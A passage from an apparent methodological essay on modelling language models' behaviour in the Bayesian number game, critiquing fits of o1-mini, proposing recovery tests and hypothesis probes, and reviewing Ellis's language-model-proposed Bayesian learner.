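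The lapse rates are also hard to compare, because in this version of the model the lapse rate is also the lowest probability that any number can get. If a respondent always accepts only 4, 16 and 64, and a learner is certain the concept is powers of four, their divergence is 0 with a lapse rate of 0. It rises to 0.13 with a lapse rate of 0.01, and to 0.65 with a rate of 0.15, because the 97 other numbers then make up most of the learner's rescaled profile. Any respondent who consistently rejects most numbers will therefore push the fitted lapse rate towards 0. o1-mini's value shows that it rarely said "yes" outside its preferred set, but this isn't evidence of careful reasoning.

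The fitted λ of 1 raises a more serious doubt. Suppose a respondent has no concepts and accepts only the number it has just seen. After seeing 16, its divergence from the Bayesian learner depends only on the sum of the learner's hundred probabilities, which is how many numbers the learner accepts in total.

| Rule bias (λ) | Total of the learner's probabilities after 16 | Divergence from a respondent who accepts only 16 |
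|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 14.2 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.72 |

The best λ for this respondent is 1, although it uses no rules. Many of the intervals that contain 16 are very wide, as are many that contain 10, 15 or 43, so any weight on intervals spreads the learner's probability over more numbers. On single-number sets, a grid search would therefore assign the maximum rule bias and a lapse rate of 0 to a respondent that only repeats the example. Bazigaran and Sohn found these same values for o1-mini.

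o1-mini did follow rules when it saw two or more numbers, so it may well have a strong rule bias. But the fitted λ combines that tendency with its failure to generalise from one number. DeepSeek-V3, which mostly accepted only the examples, would probably also get a λ close to 1. Fitting λ again without the single-number sets would remove this source of confusion.

### Why one example cannot identify the strategy

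The maximum likelihood learner's fit improves substantially on the single-number sets, which Bazigaran and Sohn take as evidence that maximum likelihood explains o1-mini's failure to generalise from one example. But these are the sets on which this learner makes the same predictions as a respondent that can only repeat what it has seen. After 16, for example, it chooses the interval containing only 16.

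The two respondents usually differ on larger sets. The maximum likelihood learner accepts every number in the smallest hypothesis that contains the examples, and that hypothesis nearly always contains other numbers. After {70, 15}, it accepts all the multiples of 5, and after {10, 3}, it accepts everything from 3 to 10. The two respondents still agree when the examples are consecutive, as in {16, 17}, or are all the numbers that fit a rule, as in {4, 16, 64} if the powers of four start at 4.

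o1-mini was not simply repeating examples, since it generalised after {70, 15}. That leaves other explanations, including some in which it averages over hypotheses like the full Bayesian learner. One is that it treats "just 16" as an ordinary concept, as plausible in advance as "even numbers". Suppose a learner considers the 34 rules and a hundred one-number concepts, all with equal priors, and says "yes" when a number has a probability of at least one half. After 16, it gives "just 16" a posterior of 0.54. Its next most probable number is 64, at 0.40, so it accepts only 16. A second, different number eliminates every one-number concept, and the learner immediately starts to follow rules.

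Another explanation is caution in answering. After 16, the baseline learner gives 64 a probability of 0.70, the highest for any number except 16 itself. A respondent with the same beliefs who says "yes" only when at least 75% sure will accept only 16. As more examples raise the probabilities, the respondent begins to say "yes" to new numbers. It would therefore appear to need more evidence than the baseline learner before it generalises, even though their beliefs are the same.

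All these respondents give identical answers after 16, but they give four different patterns of answers to three queries after {66, 78}.

| Respondent | Accepts after 16 | 72 after {66, 78} | 67 after {66, 78} | 24 after {66, 78} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the examples | 16 only | no | no | no |
| Maximum likelihood learner | 16 only | yes | yes | no |
| Rules and one-number concepts, "yes" from 0.5 | 16 only | yes | no | yes |
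| Baseline learner, "yes" from 0.75 | 16 only | yes | no | no |

The maximum likelihood learner accepts 67 because the interval from 66 to 78 has 13 members, fewer than the 16 multiples of 6. The learner without wider intervals follows the rules, so it accepts 24, which all of them contain. The cautious respondent gives 67 a probability of about 0.51 and 24 about 0.55, so it rejects both. It accepts 72 because every hypothesis that fits the examples contains it. This set is one of the 255, so o1-mini has already answered these questions.

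More generally, the sets that best separate the maximum likelihood learner from a respondent who favours rules are those whose numbers lie closer together than the members of any rule that fits them. The learner then chooses a range, while the other respondent generalises to numbers outside it. Sets such as {70, 15} or {60, 80, 10, 30} do not separate the two, because the smallest hypothesis is a rule and both choose it.

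The averages in the earlier table are also a reason to doubt the maximum likelihood account. If o1-mini nearly always accepted only the example in single-number sets, the maximum likelihood learner's divergence on those sets was close to 0. Its average on the larger sets must then have been higher than its overall average of 0.42.

How much worse the fit is depends on how many of the 255 sets contain one number. If a quarter of them do, and the baseline learner's divergence on those is about 0.85, a typical value for a respondent that repeats the example, the averages for the larger sets would be 0.46 for the baseline learner and 0.56 for maximum likelihood. The full learner would then fit o1-mini better on the larger sets, which are the ones that can distinguish the strategies. This would hold whenever more than about a sixth of the sets contained one number.

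### Two explanations that conflict

Bazigaran and Sohn explain o1-mini's behaviour partly by its rule bias and partly by maximum likelihood. These explanations are hard to reconcile. A λ of 1 means the learner has no interval concepts, but the maximum likelihood learner can avoid generalising beyond 16 only because its list of concepts includes the interval "just 16".

Without intervals, a maximum likelihood learner must choose the smallest rule. After 16, it would choose powers of four and accept 4 and 64. After 43, it would choose the ten numbers that end in 3. Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini accepted only 43, so this simple combination of the two explanations gives the wrong prediction for 43.

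The two calculations are consistent. The λ of 1 comes from fitting the full learner, and λ has no effect on the maximum likelihood version, which ignores the prior. Each result describes the best member of a different family of models. They conflict if we take both as claims about the same respondent, who would have to both lack intervals and depend on them.

One way to reconcile them is to separate one-number concepts from wider ranges. A respondent might consider "just 16" natural but never think of "12 to 20". This is the third respondent in the table above, and it needs no maximum likelihood step. Bazigaran and Sohn point out that o1-mini might also use rules missing from their list, such as ones built from several operations. Since 3 and 10 are triangular numbers, a model using the rule "triangular numbers" could answer sensibly after {10, 3} without using a range.

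### People and the size principle

The size principle is central to Tenenbaum's account of human generalisation, and removing it made the learner's predictions clearly worse in the original experiment. In these results, however, removing it slightly improves the fit to people, lowering the divergence from 0.36 to 0.33.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the original experiment, the weak-sampling learner failed only on the four-number sets. Half of those sets contained closely spaced numbers of a kind rare in the larger dataset. The larger dataset also contains sets for which people do not choose the narrowest rule.

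After {66, 78}, for example, a learner without the size principle no longer favours multiples of 6 over even numbers, which brings it closer to people. But removing the principle also shifts probability from rules to intervals. In a learner with equal priors within each group, the intervals' share of the posterior rises from 51% to 77%, because wide intervals no longer lose probability for their size. The predictions become flatter overall, which alone could bring them closer to people's averaged answers.

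Adjusting λ and the lapse rate in the learner that keeps the size principle gives an even better fit, 0.30. Bazigaran and Sohn did not adjust those parameters for the altered versions, so we can't tell from the table whether a tuned learner without the size principle would do better than 0.30. Without that comparison, the results don't justify concluding that people ignore how the examples were chosen. They do show that the baseline's particular combination of λ, lapse rate and size principle makes its predictions too confident to match these participants.

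The same limitation affects the o1-mini column. Maximum likelihood has no λ to tune, but the learner that uses the single best hypothesis does. Tuning λ might have lowered that learner's divergence of 0.50, which is already close to the tuned full learner's 0.49.

### What a fit says about the computation

Even if maximum likelihood had matched o1-mini on every set, o1-mini might have used a different procedure that gave the same answers. Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that limited memory capacity may keep o1-mini from considering several hypotheses at once. They offer this only as a possibility for future research, and their experiment did not vary how much o1-mini had to keep track of.

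*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this gap between answers and computation is wider for language models than for people. Decades of work in psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology have narrowed the strategies researchers need to consider for people. Psychologists also know a good deal about how attention, motivation and memory affect people's answers. Researchers know much less about which strategies a language model may have learned, or how prompt formatting and the way the model splits text into pieces affect its answers. A behavioural result that would settle a question about people may therefore leave several explanations open for a language model.

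The talk recommends mechanistic interpretability, which studies the activity inside a network. A researcher could look for signs that the network represents "powers of two" and "squares" at the same time when given 16, and test whether suppressing one of them changes its answer about 32. Only OpenAI could have done this with o1-mini, because it never released the model's weights. Outsiders could try it with Llama-3-8B, although that model's answers show much less structure to explain.

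Behavioural experiments can also provide stronger evidence than a fit to one fixed set of questions. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) fits models from research on human perception to language models' estimates. One of these models treats each estimate as a weighted average of the stimulus and a fixed prior expectation. The study uses the fitted models to measure how the estimates change when the experimenter alters the conditions, and does not count a good fit under constant conditions as evidence of Bayesian behaviour. It also observes that a very accurate language model shows little pull towards its prior, which makes the prior hard to detect. In the number game, sets with obvious answers also make the prior hard to detect.

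Asking for a probability instead of "yes" or "no" would be informative in the number game. Given the example 16, the maximum likelihood learner assigns a probability of 0 to both 64 and 63. The baseline learner assigns 0.70 to 64 and about 0.05 to 63, even if it would not answer "yes" to either. If a language model rated 64 well above 63, this would suggest that it was using information about 16 and that its earlier "no" answers were more likely due to caution.

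Conclusions about o1-mini may not apply to other models. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models with 3 to 70 billion weights on tasks where evidence arrives over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities and accumulating evidence, and their updates occasionally matched the exact posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* disputes the common assumption that language models can't do principled Bayesian updating in context. Neither study used the number game, but both make it less likely that a model's failure in the game comes from a general inability to weigh hypotheses.

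On at least one set in the game, the three newer models in *CogGym* did not behave like maximum likelihood learners with a full list of intervals. After {15, 39, 35}, such a learner would choose the interval from 15 to 39, which has 25 members, over the set of all 50 odd numbers. It would therefore reject 41, which the three models accepted every time.

### Testing the method on known respondents

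Before interpreting a fit, a researcher can test the method on a case where the right answer is known. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a practical guide to this kind of modelling for psychologists, and it starts with the question of what we can learn about the mind from a model.

In parameter recovery, the researcher chooses parameter values, simulates a respondent with those values, fits the model to the simulated answers and compares the estimates with the original values. *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information* used this method in a study of visual perception to test whether stronger likelihoods could be told apart from weaker priors. The correlations between the original and recovered values were about 0.9 or higher. Models of the number game need the same check, because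 a strong prior for a narrow rule and a strict use of the size principle can lead to the same answers.

Model recovery tests whether a method can identify the correct model among several. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* compared two explanations of why people extend a learned expectation to similar things. The study simulated 120 data sets with each model and fitted both models to every set. The correct model fitted better in 104 of the 120 sets simulated with one model and 101 of the 120 simulated with the other. The wrong model therefore fitted better about one time in seven, even though the study was designed to separate the two.

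Lake and colleagues ran a related test on the number game. They gave 1,600 artificial example sets, half from rules and half from intervals, to the network they had trained to imitate the Bayesian learner. They then tried to work out from the network's predictions which hypothesis had produced each set. Their method identified the exact rule for 97.1% of the rule sets but the exact interval for only 1.9% of the interval sets.

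Lake and colleagues expected the low figure, since neighbouring intervals such as 15 to 24 and 16 to 24 lead to almost the same answers. The high figure is a best case, because each set had two to five numbers and they kept only sets from which the Bayesian learner itself could recover the rule. Their test shows that a researcher can identify a rule from a respondent's predictions when the examples are informative. It does not show this for single-number sets, where Bazigaran and Sohn found the largest difference between people and o1-mini.

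For a full test of o1-mini, the researcher would simulate each of the four respondents in the table on all 255 sets, with ten answers per query, then run the same grid search and altered learners on each simulation and record which version won. If maximum likelihood won only for the respondent that used it, Bazigaran and Sohn's interpretation would be much stronger. If it also won for the cautious respondent or the one with one-number concepts, their result would also be compatible with that respondent. The researcher should report results separately for each set size, because the single-number sets would favour maximum likelihood for all four respondents.

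## Asking for the hypothesis itself as well as for predictions

After 16, the Gureckis Lab's Bayesian learner gives 96 a probability of 0.24 and 88 a probability of 0.14. Nearly all the hypotheses on its list that contain 16 treat those two numbers alike. The main exception is "ends in 6", so that hypothesis must account for the difference. A researcher who found the same gap in a language model's answers could not be so sure of the cause, because the model might be using "multiples of 16". That concept also favours 96 over 88, but the standard list stops at multiples of 12.

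Asking about 86 and 80 would help here, because only the first ends in 6 and only the second is a multiple of 16. But there is always another hypothesis that fits the answers so far. *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, a teaching page, describes hypothesis averaging as a vote weighted by the posterior. A yes/no answer gives only the result of that vote, so a researcher who wants to know which hypotheses were on each side can ask about them directly.

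### Three probes, one posterior

A researcher can question a respondent about the same example set in three ways. In predicting members, the respondent says whether a query number belongs. In judging, the researcher states a hypothesis, such as "powers of two", and asks how likely it is to be the program's rule. In proposing, the respondent sees only the examples and comes up with a rule.

A Bayesian learner answers all three from one posterior. The table shows the answers of the four-hypothesis learner described earlier, which assumes strong sampling, meaning that the program draws examples at random from the concept.

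| Question | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Does 32 belong? | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Does 24 belong? | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Does 17 belong? | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Is the rule "powers of two"? | 0.38 | 0.9996 |
| Is the rule "even numbers"? | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Is the rule "12 to 20"? | 0.30 | 0.00 |

If the learner proposes rules by sampling them from the posterior, it will propose each one at the rate shown in the last three rows. After all four examples, it will propose "powers of two" almost every time.

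Changing the learner's assumptions changes all its answers together. For example, under weak sampling with equal priors, a learner who sees 16, 8, 2 and 64 would give "powers of two" and "even numbers" a probability of 0.50 each, propose each half the time, and give 24 a probability of 0.50. So an unusual prior or sampling assumption can't by itself explain why a respondent judges "powers of two" to be nearly certain and still accepts 24.

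Some of these checks don't even require a list of hypotheses. If the rule is "powers of two", then 32 belongs, so a coherent respondent can't consider the rule more probable than the number. In general, for any hypothesis h and query number y,

P(y belongs) ≥ P(h) if h contains y, and P(y belongs) ≤ 1 − P(h) if it does not.

Since 32 is a power of two and 24 is not, a respondent who is 95% sure the rule is "powers of two" must give 32 a probability of at least 0.95 and 24 a probability of at most 0.05. Otherwise, the respondent's answers are inconsistent with each other, whatever the prior. This test requires respondents to state probabilities, because the share of "yes" answers can be far from their confidence.

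### What language models do

*Hypothesis generation and updating in large language models*, published in May 2026, compares the hypotheses that language models state with the predictions they make. It found that a Bayesian model with two adjustable parameters often describes language models well. By default, language models behave as if the examples were drawn at random from the concept itself, an assumption called strong sampling, so they treat a run of powers of two as evidence against "even numbers".

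That seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models show no preference for narrow concepts when given a plain prompt. But that finding came from older models, whose low scores partly reflected how readily they answered "yes".

The May 2026 study also found that thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, moves the model towards its prior. A common way to represent such a shift is to raise the likelihood to a power w:

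P(h | X) ∝ P(h) × P(X | h)ʷ

When w is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and when w is below 1, each example counts for less. If w is ½, four examples count as much as two would in ordinary inference, and the odds of "powers of two" over "even numbers" after 16, 8, 2 and 64 are about 51 to 1 instead of about 2,600 to 1. As w approaches 0, the relative probabilities of the hypotheses that fit the examples approach those in the prior.

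Such a shift could make a model more like people. Prystawski and colleagues analysed "exception-weighted rules", one of the models their AI agents wrote for the human number game data. It too treats each example as weaker evidence than an ideal Bayesian learner would, and it gives a higher prior to some concepts, such as "numbers above 50". Lake and colleagues had found little benefit from flattening the learner's whole posterior, but that weakens the prior as well as the evidence.

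Whether a model benefits from relying more on its prior depends on how good that prior is. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave language models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule as flips accumulated, and their errors came mainly from poorly calibrated priors. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* found that, in its evidence-gathering task, extended reasoning made models' inferences better and more human-like but helped much less with choosing what evidence to gather. Neither result is about numbers and hidden rules, so it remains an open question how human-like a thinking model's prior is in the number game.

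### Judging and proposing

The models in the May 2026 study picked more correct hypotheses when judging than when proposing. Their proposals were also simpler and more rule-like.

One explanation is that the model often fails to generate the right hypothesis. To propose "multiples of 6" after seeing 66 and 78, a respondent has to search through the properties the numbers share, whereas judging that hypothesis only requires dividing each number by six. This explanation fits Padmanabhan and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o did much better when the prompt supplied the relevant properties.

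But a respondent with one posterior could also show a gap between judging and proposing. Suppose the four-hypothesis learner has seen only 16. It judges by choosing the most probable rule from a list, and proposes by drawing one rule at random from its posterior. The most probable rule is "powers of two", at 38%, so if that is the correct answer, the learner scores 100% at judging and 38% at proposing. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the gap almost disappears, because the learner proposes "powers of two" nearly every time. A gap that persists on sets as clear as this one is much better evidence of a failure to search.

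Proposals can also make a respondent look more committed to rules than it is. After {66, 78}, the full Bayesian learner with a rule bias (λ) of 1/2 and equal priors within each group gives 0.37 of the posterior to "multiples of 6" and 0.51 to the intervals combined. That 0.51 is spread over so many intervals that even the most probable one, "66 to 78", gets less than 0.004. A learner that proposes its most probable hypothesis will therefore choose "multiples of 6", although it gives more than half its posterior to intervals. A learner that draws its proposals at random from its posterior will propose an interval about half the time, and rarely the same one twice.

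Predictions would reveal the difference. The same learner gives 67 a probability of about 0.51, all of it from intervals, so a researcher who heard only "multiples of 6" would wrongly expect the learner to firmly reject 67. The rule-like proposals of language models are therefore weak evidence that they don't generalise by closeness, unless the researcher has collected many proposals for each set or asked specifically about ranges.

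Models' explanations of their answers often include a hypothesis that the prompt didn't ask for. In *CogGym*, the three models accepted 41 after {15, 39, 35} on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. The researcher chose the number 41, however, and the explanation may depend on that choice. A model asked about 36 might have mentioned the thirties instead. Asking for the rule in a separate prompt, before any query, avoids this problem.

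### Does the rule hold far from the examples?

The May 2026 study reports another mismatch, this time within the predictions. The models answered as if they were applying a rule near the examples, but not in parts of the range that the examples didn't cover.

To test for this, a researcher chooses examples that cover only part of the range and compares queries inside and outside that part. Suppose the program has produced 10, 20 and 30. A respondent who accepts 40 and rejects 41 appears to have found "multiples of ten". If it is applying that rule, it should also accept 90 and reject 91, because the rule does not depend on distance from the examples. The full Bayesian learner, again with λ at 1/2, gives 40 a probability of 0.99 and 90 a probability of 0.98, with the small difference coming from the intervals.

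A respondent who accepts 40 but not 90 is combining arithmetic with closeness in a way that neither a rule concept nor an interval concept can produce alone. This differs from o1-mini, which seemed to follow rules and ignore distance. Most tests on sets like {60, 80, 10, 30} would not detect this combination, because the examples are already spread over much of the range. The set {15, 39, 35} would be a better test. If the three models in *CogGym* really used the rule "odd numbers", they should accept 97 as readily as 41.

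A model that fails this test may still have a rule, but one with a limit, such as "multiples of ten up to 50". That concept has five members, so after three examples the size principle favours it over "multiples of ten" by (10/5)³, or 8 to 1. For "multiples of ten up to 30", the ratio is about 37 to 1. If a learner behaves as if under strong sampling, the absence of examples above 30 is evidence for a limit there. Normally a low prior for rules with arbitrary limits outweighs this evidence, and the standard list leaves such rules out altogether. A model with a higher prior for them would fail the extrapolation test even though it was reasoning correctly.

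Numbers far from the examples can help separate these cases. A model using a rule with a limit should reject both 90 and 91, and should rate "multiples of ten up to 50" highly when asked to judge it. A model that has learned only a local pattern might also give similar answers for 90 and 91, but those answers would be more likely to follow its general tendency towards "yes" or "no". If a model proposes "multiples of ten" without a limit and then rejects 90, its predictions don't come from that proposal.

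A model may also have the right rule but apply it badly. A researcher can check this by stating the rule in the prompt and asking about the same numbers. Multiples of ten should be easy for any recent model to identify, but powers of seven or numbers of the form 2ⁿ + 1 may not be.

### Inferring something and using it

Two studies of other tasks suggest that the step from a hypothesis to a prediction can fail on its own. In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues tested inference and prediction separately. In the estimation task, the model has to infer an unknown quantity, and in the prediction task, it has to use what it inferred to forecast an outcome. A harder version of the prediction task presents the observations through a user persona, so the model has to infer the persona as well as the hidden state.

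The larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities, but their predictions were not reliably better. This is odd. Suppose a coin has landed heads in about 70% of a long series of flips. Someone who estimates its probability of heads at 0.7 needs to do almost nothing more to forecast the next flip. A model that gets the estimate right and the forecast wrong probably isn't deriving the forecast from the estimate.

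*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) found a similar gap in rock–paper–scissors and in a one-player game with random sequences. A model can recognise which strategy a player is using without producing moves that follow it. It can also get the overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors right while missing how each move depends on earlier moves. The models were unreliable at reproducing the more complex dependencies even when the prompt stated the rules.

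This last result matters for interpreting the number game, because when a model fails to follow a stated rule, faulty inference can't be the cause. Gupta and colleagues found that when their prompts stated a coin's bias and also showed a series of flips, the flips influenced the models more than the stated bias did. So a model told "the rule is multiples of ten" and shown only 10, 20 and 30 might still be swayed by the examples. Stating the rule without any examples is a cleaner check, and Padmanabhan and colleagues did this in their test of number knowledge, which GPT-4o passed almost perfectly.

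In the number game, many hypotheses are plausible at once, which was not the case in *BayesBench* or the rock–paper–scissors study. A model could identify the most probable hypothesis correctly and still predict badly because it didn't take the others into account. A fair test therefore compares its predictions with the whole range of hypotheses it proposes, which requires many proposals for each example set.

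### Could the questions explain the gap?

Judging a hypothesis usually calls for a "yes" or a choice from a list, while proposing one calls for free text. A model inclined to say "yes" will accept incorrect hypotheses as well as correct ones, so reporting only how often models accept the correct rule could make this inclination look like understanding. Studies therefore need to include hypotheses that don't fit.

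The wording of a judging question can also change the right answer. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the right answer to "Could the rule be even numbers?" is "yes", since all four examples are even, but the right answer to "Is the rule even numbers?" is "no". Asking the model to choose between "even numbers" and "powers of two" avoids this ambiguity and prevents a general preference for "yes" from affecting the result, provided the researcher varies the order of the options.

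Free-text answers are hard to score. Even for simple predictions, Padmanabhan and colleagues had to search the models' responses for phrases such as "yes" and "I think it will also produce". They counted "likely" as a "yes" provided that "unlikely" did not appear. Read literally, this rule would also count "not likely" as a "yes". Proposed hypotheses are harder to score than predictions. A program has to turn "numbers that keep doubling" into a set of numbers, decide whether that set includes 1, and decide which numbers count as "around 16". If the scoring handles familiar rules better than vague ranges, it will exaggerate how rule-like the proposals are.

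Question format can affect how a model updates its beliefs as well as how it reports them. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of having a language model incorporate evidence into its beliefs. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a heuristic the model had learned. The heuristic often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation, so a format that makes a model more consistent with Bayes' rule can also make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' own probabilities describe the world badly, since Bayes' rule carries any error in the prior or likelihood into the posterior.

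A direct test of the search explanation would be to collect a few dozen of the model's proposed rules for each example set, then ask it to choose between its most frequent proposal and a better-fitting rule it never proposed. If it reliably chooses the new rule, its proposals were poor because its search missed that rule. If it tends to choose its own, the two probes agree on the model's hypothesis, and the difference in scores has another cause.

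### People under the same tests

We shouldn't assume that people would pass. The large human dataset contains only yes/no predictions, so it can't show whether people judge hypotheses better than they propose them. There is good reason to expect that they do, at least for {66, 78}. People's predictions for that set mostly didn't follow "multiples of 6", but many people would presumably see that the rule fits once someone mentioned it. Asking them to judge the rule would also show whether they had missed it or found it less natural than "even numbers", which their predictions don't reveal.

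The order of the examples could matter for people too. It doesn't affect the Bayesian learner, because the likelihood is a product, which is the same in any order. But *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models people as keeping a small pool of competing hypotheses and revising them as examples arrive one at a time. A learner like that might start with squares if it sees 16 first, then have to abandon them when it sees 8. If it sees 2 and 8 first, it might never consider squares.

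A language model usually sees all the examples in one prompt, but they still appear in some order. Shuffling them would be easy to add to all three probes. If a model's proposals change with the order but its judgements don't, the order is probably affecting which hypotheses it finds. Giving people the same shuffled sets would show whether their proposals change in the same way.

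## Using a language model inside the Bayesian learner

A fixed list of hypotheses will always leave out some rules that people use, such as "contains an 8". Instead of writing a list, a researcher can have a language model suggest concepts in plain English for each example set, then use Bayes' rule to weigh the suggestions. Ellis (2023), in *Modeling Human-like Concept Learning with Bayesian Inference over Natural Language*, tried this on the number game with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code that is now several generations old. (The conference version of the paper, *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, is the source of the "odds but also 16" example.)

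A yes/no question tests both the ability to come up with concepts and the ability to judge how probable each one is. This design separates the two, so it might show which one explains the gap between language models and people.

### From 16 to a prediction

The prompt for Codex adapts the instructions that Tenenbaum's participants read. It lists the four sample concepts from those instructions, such as "The number is even", then gives the example numbers and ends with "The number is". Codex completes the sentence, and each completion is a proposed concept. Suppose that, given the single example 16, it produces six completions: "divisible by 8" twice, "divisible by 4", "between 8 and 22", "even and less than 30", and "odd", which is wrong because 16 is even.

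The next step removes the duplicate, so that "divisible by 8" doesn't count double just because Codex tends to suggest it. The standard method, importance sampling, keeps both copies but divides each concept's weight by the probability that the model would propose it. OpenAI did not make that probability available for GPT-4, which proposed the concepts in a second experiment, so Ellis removed duplicates throughout instead. This only catches repeated descriptions, so if Codex had also suggested "a multiple of 8", the same twelve numbers would have counted twice.

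Codex then translates each description into a short Python function, and the computer runs it on every number from 1 to 100 to list the concept's members. This makes vague descriptions exact, since the function has to accept or reject each number, including 8 and 22. The likelihood is the noisy version that Bazigaran and Sohn also use, in which a small share ε of examples are random numbers.

The prior applies to the description. In one version, a small language model called CodeGen calculates how probable the description is as a piece of text, so a strange phrase like "odds but also 16" gets a low prior. This is the pretrained prior. The tuned prior uses another network to turn the description into 384 numbers that represent its meaning:

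P(C) ∝ e^(θ · φ(C))

Here φ(C) is the list of 384 numbers and θ is a list of 384 weights, one for each number. The computer adjusts θ until the learner's predictions match human ratings as closely as possible. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar priors, so adjusting θ to change the prior for "divisible by 8" also changes the prior for "divisible by 4".

The table completes the example with ε at 0.1 and made-up priors.

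| Description | Members | Likelihood of 16 | Relative prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 8 | 12 | 0.076 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Divisible by 4 | 25 | 0.037 | 4 | 0.23 |
| Between 8 and 22 | 15 | 0.061 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Even and less than 30 | 14 | 0.065 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Odd | 50 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.01 |

The mistaken proposal has little effect on the predictions because its likelihood is so low. Hypothesis averaging gives 24 a probability of 0.80 and 17 a probability of 0.20. But 32 and 40 both get 0.70, because Codex's proposals did not include "powers of two" and the learner can only weigh the concepts it is given.

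The last two adjustments are fitted to the human ratings. The first uses a temperature T. It raises each concept's weight to the power 1/T, then scales the results to add up to 1. With T at 2, the posterior probability of "divisible by 8" falls from 0.47 to 0.34, and the probability of 17 rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The second is a Platt transform, which multiplies the log-odds of every prediction by one constant and adds another, in case people's ratings from 1 to 7 don't correspond exactly to probabilities.

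### How well it fits people's ratings

Ellis tested the learner on the ratings from Tenenbaum's eight participants. With the pretrained prior, it fitted them fairly well after 50 to 100 proposals. With the tuned prior and 100 proposals, it fitted held-out ratings closely, with an R² of 0.95. Importance sampling gave an R² of 0.90, so removing duplicates did no harm.

The number of proposals matters because Codex has to propose a useful concept at least once. If Codex has a 5% chance of proposing a concept on each attempt, it has a 40% chance of proposing it at least once in 10 attempts, 92% in 50 and 99% in 100. The fit was poor when Codex proposed concepts without seeing the examples, because it rarely proposed relevant ones.

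The R² of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. Tenenbaum's fixed list, with a prior set by hand, had already reached 0.91 on the same experiment. The new learner has around 400 adjustable parameters, nearly all in the tuned prior, but the data consist of only about 240 average ratings (eight example sets with thirty queries each). Ellis held out each rating when predicting it, but the learner could still train on ratings of other numbers for the same example set. A good score therefore doesn't show that the tuned prior would work on a new example set.

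The clearer advantage is that the learner needed only about 100 proposals per set, whereas Tenenbaum's needed more than 5,000 hypotheses. It also didn't require anyone to decide in advance which rules to include. Ellis suggests that each person might need to consider only a couple of dozen concepts, since 50 to 100 proposals were enough to predict the average of eight people. But we can't tell from an average how many concepts each person considered.

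English descriptions worked much better than Python programs as hypotheses, even when the prior over programs was also tuned on people. The learner also matched people better than DreamCoder did. DreamCoder is an earlier system that searches for programs built from parts such as powers, multiples and intervals. It tried about 10,000 programs per example set in each round and found good ones for all eight sets. However, its prior was tuned to explain the example sets, not to match human ratings, so the comparison with DreamCoder doesn't show how much of the advantage came from using English.

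### Having concepts and weighing them

Ellis also tested GPT-4 directly on the number game. He gave it the same four sample concepts in the prompt, asked whether a number belonged, and sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1. GPT-4's judgements were "decidedly different from humans". A general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" is unlikely to be the main reason, because a Platt transform fitted to the human ratings can largely correct for that tendency.

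However, the transform can't restore distinctions that are missing from the answers. Tenenbaum's participants rated 17 above 87 after seeing 16. If GPT-4 answered "no" ten times for each number, both would get the same score, even if the model assigned 17 a higher probability.

The number game results can't show that language models have the right concepts but weigh them badly, because Codex proposed the concepts and GPT-4 gave the direct answers. In a second experiment, GPT-4 did both. The task, which 1,596 people had already done, was to learn 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue object". With GPT-4's proposals reweighted, the learner accounted for 81% of the variation in human responses, far more than GPT-4 did when asked directly. But tuning the prior on human responses was critical to that result, and GPT-4's direct answers were not tuned in this way.

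The reweighting also applies the size principle, even if the language model does not. Suppose a language model is given 16, 8, 2 and 64, and proposes "even numbers" 99 times and "powers of two" once. If these counts are treated as probabilities, 24 has a 99% chance of belonging to the concept. Removing duplicates leaves one copy of each concept, and with equal priors and no noise, the likelihood then favours "powers of two" by about 2,600 to 1. The combined learner therefore rejects 24, as people do, although the language model's proposals did not favour the narrower concept.

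A good fit may therefore show only that the right concept appeared somewhere among the proposals. Llama 2, an open model presumably weaker than Codex, did worse as the proposer with few proposals but nearly matched Codex with enough of them. The better the reweighting makes up for a poor proposer, the less we can learn about the proposer from the final fit.

The set {15, 39, 35} from *CogGym* shows how this could work with newer models. When asked directly, these models accepted 41 every time because it is odd, while only 18% of people did. If a model also proposed "from 10 to 19 or from 30 to 39", which has 20 members, the size principle would favour that concept over the 50 odd numbers by (50/20)³, or about 16 to 1. With equal priors, the probability that 41 belongs would be 0.06. If "odd numbers" had a prior about three and a half times as high, the probability would be 0.18, the same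 as the human figure. Reweighting could close the gap, provided the model proposed the second concept, but the match would mean little because a suitable prior could produce almost any figure.

A better test would use one current model throughout and compare its direct answers with three sets of predictions based on its own proposals. The first set predicts, for each number, the share of all proposals, duplicates included, that contain it. The second removes duplicates and applies the likelihood, and the third also adds a tuned prior. If the first set matched people's judgements, the model would be weighing concepts well and the yes/no question would be the problem. If the match first appeared in the second set, the model would be failing to use the size principle. If it appeared only in the third, the model would be missing something about which concepts people find natural.

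### Revising a small pool of concepts

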